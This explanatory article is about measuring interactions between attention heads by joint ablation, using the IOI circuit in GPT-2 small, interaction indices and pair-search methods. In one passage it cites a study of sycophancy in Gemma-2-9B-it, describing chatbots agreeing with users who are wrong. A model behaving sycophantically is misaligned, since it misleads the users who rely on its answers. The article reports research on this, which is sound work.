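# What Joint Ablation of Attention Heads Can and Cannot Show About Circuits

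## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Joint ablation is an experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The experimenter switches off two or more components of a language model together, measures the drop in performance on some task, and compares it with the sum of the drops from switching off each component alone. The components are usually attention heads, of which even a small model has more than a hundred. When the two figures differ greatly, researchers often call the heads "synergistic" and place them in one circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a specified behaviour. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on how the parts of the model connect.

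### Inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers use it partly because it is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all, and researchers have studied some of them individually.

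For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers long. The vector starts as the sum of two parts, one standing for the token and one for its position in the text. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The vector that a layer receives at position *i* is therefore an exact sum:

$$x_i = \text{token}(i) + \text{position}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

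Here *c* runs over all the components in earlier layers, and Δ_c(*i*) is what component *c* added at that position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

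Each layer of GPT-2 consists of attention heads followed by a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at the present position matches the key at an earlier one, the more weight the earlier position gets. A head "attends to" a token when this weight is large. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the present position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what gets copied. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors has only 64 numbers, so a single head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream.

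Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by the vector's overall size, and then applies a learned linear map. The stream itself is a plain sum of contributions, but the divisor depends on all of them, so removing one head changes the scale at which later components receive the rest.

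### Heads in the same layer cannot read each other

All the heads in a layer read the same version of the stream, and the model then adds their outputs to it. So within a single run of the model, the output of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) cannot depend on the output of head 9.9. If ablating both causes damage that differs from the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, the interaction must arise later. It may arise in an MLP, a head in a later layer, a layer normalisation, or the calculation that turns logits into a damage score.

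Heads in different layers can interact in more ways. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head's output can affect a later head, through the later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, and changes to the values affect what it copies.

The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attends from "B" to the previous token and writes the information that "A" came before it into the position of "B". The induction head's key at that position includes this information, so it matches the query at the new "A". In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, induction heads appeared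 only when there were at least two layers, because a one-layer model has no earlier head to provide this information.

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and 792 of them share a layer. The other 9,504 pairs, with three channels each, give 28,512 possible head-to-head connections. In the preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the model's weights to score each connection by how well the directions that the earlier head writes to line up with those that the later head reads from. Only 1,051 were unusually strong for their kind. The weights permit these connections, but the scores don't show whether the model uses one on a given prompt. Being in different layers therefore makes a direct connection between two heads possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a head can easily write to directions that a given later head doesn't read from.

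### What ablation does

Ablating a head means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then running the rest of the model with that value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of texts. A third method uses the head's output on a different prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. The choice of method can distort the result, sometimes badly, and these distortions need separate discussion.

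The damage is the fall in the output measure the experimenter has chosen. It can be negative, because ablating some heads raises that measure.

The effect of removing one attention head from a transformer frequently depends on which other components are present. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that treating the damage from a single ablation as a fixed measure of the head's importance assumes no such dependence. Heads interact through the residual stream, layer normalisation couples their contributions, and later components compensate for missing ones. Researchers ablate heads jointly because of these interactions, but the results are hard to interpret because any of the interactions can make the joint damage differ from the sum of the damage from single ablations.

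### The running example: the IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

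Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. A later study of the same model and task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), gives an accuracy of only 79.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that accuracy requires the correct name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while the logit difference compares only the two names. So a head could matter for one measure and hardly at all for the other.

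Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. This method changes only what one component receives from another and holds everything else fixed. They first found the heads that feed the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Attend one token back and leave a record of "John" at "went" |
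| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | Attend to "went" by way of the record there, and add to the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and shift the name movers' queries away from "John" |
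| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7 in layer 9; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 in layer 10; 11.2 and 11.9 in layer 11 | the final "to" | Contribute little in the intact model, and take over much of the copying when the name movers are gone |

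In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". This is an unusual role for induction heads, which are known for copying repeated sequences. Copying here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", which the task does not call for.

The last two groups in the table cause most of the problems for joint ablation. A negative name mover is a suppressing head, which lowers the score of a token that earlier components have raised. When Wang and colleagues ran the 26-head circuit by itself with head 11.10 already removed, also removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, a negative damage of nearly one logit. It is unclear why training produces heads that work against the right answer, though Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.

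Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers they had identified. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a 2026 preprint by Gong, Lu and colleagues, repeated the test and reported a fall from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%. The baselines differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but in both cases the model still does the task without its three main copying heads. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, while others copy both names or favour the wrong one.

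Researchers can test a method for finding connected heads by running it on GPT-2 small and comparing the results with the known connections in the IOI circuit. However, the circuit covers only heads. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs do something essential that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues also say that they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

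### Three things "these heads form a circuit" can mean

Someone who says that two heads form a circuit, or belong to the same one, may mean only that both matter to the task. On IOI, S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 both matter, even though they push the answer in opposite directions. Ablation can show that heads matter in this sense, provided the experimenter accounts for backup heads, which seem irrelevant until other heads are ablated.

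A stronger reading is that the heads are connected, either because information passes from one to the other or because their outputs meet in a later component. Saying that the outputs meet is not very informative unless the speaker specifies where, because if two heads both affect the logits at the final "to", their effects must meet somewhere, at the latest in the residual stream at that position. For example, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output. Both attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, and the residual stream adds their contributions together, but this addition does not make either head's contribution depend on the other's.

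The strongest reading is that the result depends on the combination. One head uses the other's output, or a later component combines the two outputs in a way that is more than a sum. This is joint computation, which is what readers normally take "circuit" to mean. The S-inhibition heads and the name movers work this way. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with ones that carried the right name but the wrong position for it, the average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to −0.99. The name movers still copied a name, but now tended to copy "John". A name mover's contribution therefore depends on what the S-inhibition heads have written, which a list of separate contributions would leave out.

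A large interaction between two heads shows that the damage from removing one depends on whether the other is still there. Because this is a kind of dependence, it is easy to miss that arguments from synergy usually move from "both heads matter" to "the result depends on their combination" without justification. The interaction describes the model under ablation, which can differ greatly from the intact model. Backup heads, for example, do little in the intact model and become important only after the experimenter removes the name movers. Showing joint computation also requires identifying which component combines the heads' contributions and showing that it does so when nothing is removed.

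A typical example comes from *Gotta Catch them all*, a preprint on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model much larger than GPT-2 small. They report that removing heads 9 and 3 of layer 22 together disrupts the model substantially more than removing either one alone, and they take this to indicate "complementary computations". As worded, the comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because if removing each head does some damage and the effects simply add up, removing both will also do more damage than removing either one. The two heads are also in the same layer, so neither can use the other's output. A later component may well combine their outputs, and Jain and colleagues could be right about these heads, but the joint damage does not identify any such component.

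## How synergy between heads is measured

### Four runs for one pair

To measure the interaction between two heads, A and B, the experimenter runs the model on the same prompts under four conditions: intact, with A ablated, with B ablated, and with both ablated. Each run gives an average score on the chosen output measure, for instance the logit difference. The damage D(A) is the intact score minus the score without A, and D(B) and D(AB) follow the same pattern. The damage interaction is

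$$I(AB) = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B)$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, 2.5 without head A, 2.6 without head B and 1.2 without both. Removing A does 0.5 of damage, removing B does 0.4, and removing both does 1.8. The interaction is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.9, so the damage is super-additive. If the logit difference without both heads were 2.3 instead, the joint damage would be 0.7 and the interaction −0.2, so the damage would be sub-additive.

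The difference D(AB) − D(B) is the damage from ablating A in a model where B is already ablated. I(AB) is therefore the amount by which the damage from ablating A grows when B is missing. In the example, it grows by 0.9, from 0.5 to 1.4. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains the discrete derivative, the corresponding quantity in game theory, in the same way, with players in place of heads. The damage from ablating B also grows by 0.9 when A is missing, from 0.4 to 1.3. Because the formula is symmetric, it can't show which head reads from the other, if either does.

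The formula only adds and subtracts, so the interaction computed from average scores is the average of the interactions on individual prompts. A pair whose interaction is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half will therefore have an average interaction of zero.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the results of zero-ablating all 15 pairs among six circuit heads in a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. For two heads in the first layer, the joint damage was 0.732 and the sum of the separate damages was 2.244, an interaction of −1.512. The paper interprets this as redundancy, and the two heads' outputs are indeed very similar. But at least one of the separate damages must be 1.122 or more, which is greater than the joint damage, so the model does better without both heads than without that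 one alone. Overlap alone wouldn't produce this, so ablating the other head must undo some of the harm.

### The ratio form

Many papers report a ratio instead of a difference:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{D(AB)}{D(A) + D(B)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the damage is additive, and the running example gives 1.8 / 0.9 = 2. The ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare models or output measures. In their sycophancy study, Jain and colleagues used it with the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablation moves the model's output probabilities from the intact model's. For a group of ten heads, they found a ratio of 0.963, which they call approximately additive, on one type of sycophancy and ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 on the other two.

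The ratio is unreliable when the expected damage is small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a preprint on medical language models, compares attention heads with selected MLP neurons and divides the interaction by the expected damage, which gives a value 1 less than the ratio above. Its largest value, +0.678, comes from an interaction of 0.122 divided by an expected damage of 0.180, while its largest interaction, −1.806, has a ratio of −0.237. For this reason, the preprint bases its conclusion on the raw interaction. It does not interpret the smaller interactions because nobody has replicated them.

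The ratio of joint damage to summed separate damages is even harder to interpret when one head is a suppressing head, because its damage is negative. If D(A) = 0.9, D(B) = −0.8 and D(AB) = 0.3, the interaction is only +0.2, but the ratio is 3. If the separate damages cancel exactly, the ratio is undefined. A paper that reports a ratio should also report the separate damages.

### Counting from presence reverses the sign

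The same four runs support a different starting point. Instead of asking what the model loses when heads go, one can ask what it gains when they are there. Let v(AB) be the score with both heads present, v(A) the score with only A present, v(B) the score with only B, and v(none) the score with neither. The presence interaction is

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

If every other head stays in the same state throughout, these are the four scores from before under new names. In particular, v(A) is the score after ablating B. The damages are then

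$$D(A) = v(AB) - v(B), \quad D(B) = v(AB) - v(A), \quad D(AB) = v(AB) - v(\text{none})$$

and substituting them into the damage interaction gives

$$I(AB) = -v(AB) + v(A) + v(B) - v(\text{none})$$

This is exactly the presence interaction with its sign reversed. In the example, 3.0 − 2.6 − 2.5 + 1.2 = −0.9.

The reversal matters because papers use the word "synergy" differently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* calls a positive damage interaction synergy and interprets it as coupling. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the presence form, written in terms of a loss, and call a positive value synergy and a negative one redundancy. The same data therefore make the example pair synergistic under one paper's convention and redundant under the other's.

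| Source | What it computes for a pair | Value in the example | How it would describe the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* | Joint damage minus the sum | +0.9 | Super-additive |
| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | Joint damage minus the sum | +0.9 | Coupled |
| Jain and colleagues | Joint damage divided by the sum | 2.0 | Super-additive |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Presence interaction | −0.9 | Redundant |

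If either of two heads can do the job alone, having both adds little to having one, but losing both is much worse than losing one. It is correct to describe the heads as redundant and the damage from losing both as super-additive. Both conventions are therefore valid, and readers need the formula to interpret a claim of "synergy".

### More than two heads

With three heads, the joint damage can depend on pairs and also on something that appears only when all three are missing. The Möbius sum separates these contributions. For a set T of ablated heads, it adds and subtracts the damages of all the subsets A of T, with the sign set by how many heads are left out:

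$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|} D(A)$$

For two heads, I(T) is the formula already given. For three, it is D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C). The damage from ablating any set of heads equals the sum of I(T) over all its non-empty subsets T. Gong and colleagues apply this expansion to the whole vector of logits rather than to a single score. They use it to prove that, when a given set of heads is ablated, another head's effect grows by the sum of all the terms that combine that head with one or more heads in the set.

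To see how the terms behave, add a third head, C, to the example. These are the scores in all eight conditions:

| | A and B present | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C present | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| C ablated | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Ablating C alone causes damage of 1.6. The pair terms are +0.9 for AB, +0.4 for AC and +0.4 for BC, and the three-way term is −1.4. Ablating all three heads together causes damage of 2.8, while the individual damages sum to 2.5, a ratio of 1.12. The ratio is close to 1 because large positive and negative interaction terms nearly cancel, so comparing only the two totals could wrongly suggest that the heads barely interact.

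MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, suggest this comparison as a quick first check and point out its limits. If ablating a set of heads together does as much damage as the sum of the single ablations, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel. If the totals differ, some interaction exists, but the check can't locate it. In the IOI circuit, for example, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times the summed damage of separate ablations. That figure doesn't show which of the 55 pairs among those heads, or which larger sets, are responsible.

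The sign rule also depends on the size of the set. When all other heads are present, the damage and presence versions have opposite signs for sets of two or four heads, and the same sign for single heads and sets of three. Applying the rule for pairs to triples would therefore give the wrong sign.

### Averaging over the state of the other heads

In the example, the presence interaction of A and B is −0.9 when C is present and 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = +0.5 when C is ablated. The interaction between two heads can therefore change sign with the context, which is the set of other heads that are present.

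Shapley-type indices come from cooperative game theory, where the problem was to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both take a weighted average of the four-term presence difference over all contexts. The Banzhaf index weights every context equally. The Shapley index gives the same total weight to each possible number of other heads present, then divides that weight evenly among the contexts with that number. With only one other head, the two indices agree, and A and B score (−0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.2.

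The Shapley-Taylor index, introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), also requires all the scores to add up to the total gain from having every head present. When it is computed only up to pairs, it divides the three-way term equally among the three pairs, so A and B score +0.5 − 1.4/3, or about +0.03. Faith-Shap uses the single and pair scores that best reproduce the values of all the subsets. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the formal conditions behind these indices, and each index is the only one that satisfies its own set. Choosing an index therefore means choosing which conditions to require, and in the example this determines the sign of the pair's score.

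A further difficulty for circuit research is that the Shapley and Banzhaf indices give little weight to the intact model. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, each of the other 142 heads can be present or ablated. The Shapley index gives the context where all of them are present a weight of 1/143, or 0.7%. The Banzhaf index gives it practically none, because it counts all contexts equally and nearly all of them are missing about half the heads. Both indices therefore mostly describe badly damaged models. They may suit an engineer who wants to delete heads, but they are weaker evidence about how the intact model works.

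### Splitting a score into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues object to giving a pair a single signed number at all. They prove, for a task that depends on the parity of three inputs, that standard pair indices either miss the interaction or misplace it. Their alternative records the range of a head's effect across contexts. They start with the gain from adding head *i* to a context C, where L is the loss:

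$$G(i \mid C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\})$$

A head's standalone gain, π, is its gain when none of the other studied heads is present. Its unique part, U, is its smallest gain in any context. Its redundant part, R = π − U, is how far its gain can fall below π, and its synergistic part, S = (largest gain) − π, is how far its gain can rise above π. U + R + S therefore equals the largest gain.

If the loss is the negative of the score, head A in the table has gains of 0.4 alone, 0.9 with B, 1.4 with C and 0.5 with both B and C. Its unique part is 0.4, its redundant part is 0 and its synergistic part is 1.0.

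For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues compute the presence interaction Δ in every context. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative one. If no value has the relevant sign, the score is zero. Because the two scores can come from different contexts, a pair can have nonzero scores for both. A and B have a synergy of 0.5, from the context without C, and a redundancy of 0.9, from the context with C. Shapley-type indices average these effects to −0.2, losing information that the separate scores preserve.

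Redundancy for a head and redundancy for a pair are different quantities with the same name. The pair AB, for example, has a redundancy of 0.9, while head A on its own has a redundancy of 0. Neither the synergy nor the redundancy score for a pair shows which context produced it, and most of the circuit may be missing in that context. Taking a maximum also tends to pick out noise, because the largest chance value grows with the number of contexts searched. Aghilar and colleagues apply a detection threshold, which should help. But their map of head pairs plots synergy minus redundancy, combining the two scores into one signed number again.

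They applied the split to ten heads of the IOI circuit. For each of the 1,024 subsets of those heads, they mean-ablated the missing heads and measured the logit difference on 30 prompts, repeating the procedure with five sets of prompts. The scores depend on which heads the study includes. The standalone gain of name mover 9.9 was −0.052 among the ten heads and −0.525 when they extended the analysis to 26, because it was then measured with 25 other heads ablated instead of nine.

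For larger problems, where one has to sample contexts, Aghilar and colleagues recommend computing all four terms of Δ in the same context and with the same replacement values, so that much of the noise cancels. This reduces the variance only if scores for subsets that differ by one head vary together more closely than scores for subsets that differ by two. The condition held for all 45 pairs of the ten IOI heads but failed in the parity task, where using the same context and replacement values made the estimates slightly worse.

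### Synergy computed from recorded activations

Information theory has its own concept of synergy, and it involves no ablation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts:

$$MI(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant} + \text{synergistic}$$

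Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and Y is whether they differ, neither flip alone gives any information about Y. Together they determine Y, so the one bit of information they provide about it is entirely synergistic.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses an extension of this idea, Integrated Information Decomposition, which tracks how information in a pair of units carries over from one time step to the next. The study applies it to pairs of attention heads, then ranks each head by how synergistic or redundant it is overall. It works with pairs because a full decomposition over all the units at once is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*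 (2026) notes.

Informational synergy can differ from the damage interaction in either direction. Two heads may jointly carry information about their own later activity that the rest of the model does not use for the task. Their informational synergy is then positive, but ablating them does no damage. Conversely, a head whose output is the same on every recorded text carries no information in this sense, but the model may still depend on that output, and setting it to zero could do serious damage.

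The *Synergistic Core* study also ablates heads that rank as synergistic, and finds that this does more damage than ablating redundant ones. This is evidence that the ranking picks out important heads. But the information score doesn't measure whether the damage from ablating two particular heads together equals the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Measuring that still takes four runs: one with neither head ablated, two with one head ablated, and one with both ablated.

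### The cost of searching all pairs

A full search of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small requires 1 intact run, 144 single ablations and 10,296 joint ablations, or 10,441 conditions in total, each tested on the whole set of prompts. All pairs share the intact run, and each single ablation is reused for every pair that contains that head. A search of this size is feasible for such a small model. Searching all triples would be much harder because there are 487,344 of them, and the number of possible subsets is about 2 × 10⁴³.

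In larger models, testing even pairs of heads takes a long time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that one ablation condition on 120 questions takes about 1.7 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. At that rate, testing every pair would take about ten days. A large search also produces more false positives. If noise alone pushes 1% of non-interacting pairs over the threshold, a search of GPT-2 small will return about a hundred of them, so a pair that stands out needs to be retested on new prompts.

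One way to reduce the number of runs is to ablate many heads at once. Suppose each run ablates each head independently with probability one half. For any pair, about a quarter of the runs keep both heads, a quarter ablate only the first, a quarter ablate only the second, and a quarter ablate both. So 5,000 runs give about 1,250 observations of each condition for every pair. The other heads also vary between runs, which adds noise, and the method has to separate their effects from those of the pair.

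Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a Fourier transform over subsets. They write the score for a mask S as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

where each coefficient F(T) represents an effect of the set T. For a pair, four times its coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction. There are as many coefficients as subsets, but the method relies on sparsity: only a few are large, and those mostly involve small sets. Kang and colleagues choose their masks so that each batch of runs yields sums of coefficients, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. They then shift the masks in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes. The shifts flip the sign of the large coefficient in a way that identifies its set. Their tests used words and sentences in the input rather than attention heads.

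Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. Their method relies on the observation that when a large set interacts strongly, its subsets usually do too. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results of random masks, with each small decision tree in the series correcting the errors of the previous ones. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, without running the model again. The trees do poorly when a large set interacts but its subsets don't.

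They also applied the method to heads in three groups of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads per group. For each group, they measured accuracy on American history questions under 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours. Testing every pair among 96 heads would have needed only 4,657 conditions, so random masking saved no conditions for pairs in an otherwise intact model. But it also covers larger sets and many contexts, and it needs fewer conditions than an exhaustive search when sets of four or five heads matter or when the number of heads is much larger.

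Butler and colleagues found that interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so these interactions must arise later in the model or come from the ablation procedure. After each ablation, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining heads to make up for the missing ones. Removing one head therefore strengthened all the others in that layer, which could create a within-layer interaction by itself.

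A simpler option is to fit an ordinary regression to the masked runs, with one column for each head and an extra column for each pair that might interact. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends starting with the single-head columns and adding pairs only if the predictions fail on masks not used in the fit. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive fit after calibration explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it. On the IOI task, a pair term did improve the predictions, and the largest of the three that Erramilli tested linked the name movers with the negative name movers.

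## Which arrangements of heads produce which interaction

All of these methods produce a list of head pairs with a signed number for each. To understand what such a number implies about how the heads are connected, it helps to invent a small arrangement of heads, calculate the four scores, and see which interaction they give.

### Five arrangements of two heads

Suppose a score depends on only two heads, A and B, and ablating a head removes its contribution and nothing else.

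| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | I(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the score requires both heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR: either head is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER: each head adds its own share | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chain: A adds 0.5 directly, and B passes on another 1.5 that it gets from A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
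| Suppression: A writes 2, and B cancels 40% of whatever A writes | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | +0.8 |

In the AND arrangement, ablating either head takes the score to zero, so ablating the other as well causes no further loss. Adding the two separate effects therefore counts the same loss twice. In the OR arrangement, either head can maintain the score without the other, so the loss appears only when both are ablated.

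Reading I(AB) as the change in the damage from ablating B once A is gone makes the chain and the suppressor easier to follow. In the chain, ablating B does 1.5 of damage in the intact model. With A gone, B has nothing to pass on, so ablating it does no damage, and the interaction is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. Ablating the suppressor in the intact model raises the score by 0.8, which is a damage of −0.8. With A gone, B has nothing to cancel, so the damage is 0 and the interaction is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. The interaction is positive only because B responds to A. If B subtracted a fixed 0.8 whatever A wrote, the damages from ablating A, B and both would be 2, −0.8 and 1.2, and the interaction would be zero.

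When B reads from A, ablating both causes sub-additive damage if A's output makes B contribute more to the score, and super-additive damage if it makes B contribute less.

When people talk about a circuit, they usually have in mind one head making another useful, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Such pairs often show sub-additive damage. Super-additive damage fits two separate routes to the same result, each able to compensate for the loss of the other, which is close to the opposite of what "synergistic" suggests. Ranking pairs by super-additive damage and calling the top ones a circuit therefore tends to find substitutes and miss chains. The top pairs may also include suppressors, which do read from the heads they oppose. The IOI circuit contains both backup heads and suppressing heads, so super-additive damage there has at least two possible explanations.

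### One wiring, three interactions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built the AND, OR and ADDER arrangements into a transformer about as small as a transformer can be. It has one layer, two heads and a residual stream one number wide. Each head writes the constant 1, and an activation function then reads the sum, x. With ReLU(z) equal to z when z is positive and to 0 otherwise, the functions are

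$$\text{AND: } \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \text{ReLU}(x)$$

When each head writes 1, the sum x is 2 with both heads present, 1 with one and 0 with neither. The AND function turns these sums into 1, 0 and 0, and the OR function turns them into 1, 1 and 0. For the ADDER, one of the heads writes 1.5 instead of 1.

In every version, the two heads share a layer and the same component reads both. With these connections fixed, changing the shape of one function moves the interaction from −1 to +1.

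Most real cases will presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the heads contribute *a* and *b* in the same direction and a later component applies a function *f* to their sum, the interaction is

$$I(AB) = f(a) + f(b) - f(a+b) - f(0)$$

The interaction is negative if *f* gets steeper as its input grows and positive if *f* levels off. With ReLU(x − 0.5), for example, the output is 1.5 with both heads and 0.5 with only one, which gives an interaction of −0.5.

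Different wiring can also produce the same interaction. If A had no direct route to the output, the chain's four scores would have exactly the AND pattern seen in the toy transformer, even though one head feeds the other in the chain and the toy transformer's two heads work in parallel.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why automated searches for circuits leave things out. Most of these searches start with a run on normal text, the clean run, and replace activations with their values from a corrupted text, such as the same sentence with another name in it. If the output changes a lot, the connection goes into the circuit. One can also start with a run on the corrupted text and restore clean activations. The literature calls the two procedures noising and denoising. They recover different things:

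| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output collapses, so the test finds both inputs | Nothing happens, because the other input is still corrupted |
| OR | Nothing happens, because the other input still works | The output comes back, so the test finds both inputs |
| ADDER | The output falls by that input's share | The output rises by that input's share |

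Only corrupting clean runs misses OR gates and can't distinguish AND from ADDER. Only restoring corrupted runs misses AND gates and can't distinguish OR from ADDER. Doing both separates all three. Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do.

For two heads A and B that do not read each other, corrupting B in a clean run lowers v by v(AB) − v(A), and restoring B in a corrupted run raises it by v(B) − v(none). The rise minus the drop is the damage interaction I(AB), which is 0 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate and 1 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate. In a full model, the corrupted run corrupts every component, not only A, so the difference measures how B interacts with all the other components together and does not identify which of them it interacts with. Chen and colleagues narrow this down by grouping connections that feed the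 same receiving component.

The search method also affects which redundant connections a circuit includes. A greedy search corrupts connections one after another and leaves the unimportant ones corrupted. At an OR gate, it discards whichever input it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit may therefore contain only one of two redundant inputs, chosen by the order of the search, which also makes the results unstable. For 1,000-connection IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that greedy searches differed from one another by about 22 more connections when they only corrupted clean runs than when they also restored clean activations in corrupted runs. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients keep every other connection clean, so they find neither input of an OR gate.

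To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measured the change in the output with KL divergence. For AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed it little. For ADDER connections, removing two changed it clearly more than removing one. The single-removal results were almost guaranteed, since the labels were already based on single removals. The double removals are more informative, and their results fit the table of arrangements.

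Chen and colleagues then looked up what each component does in the known IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For instance, an induction head required both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER. This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from one search method on one task, and they did not test it statistically.

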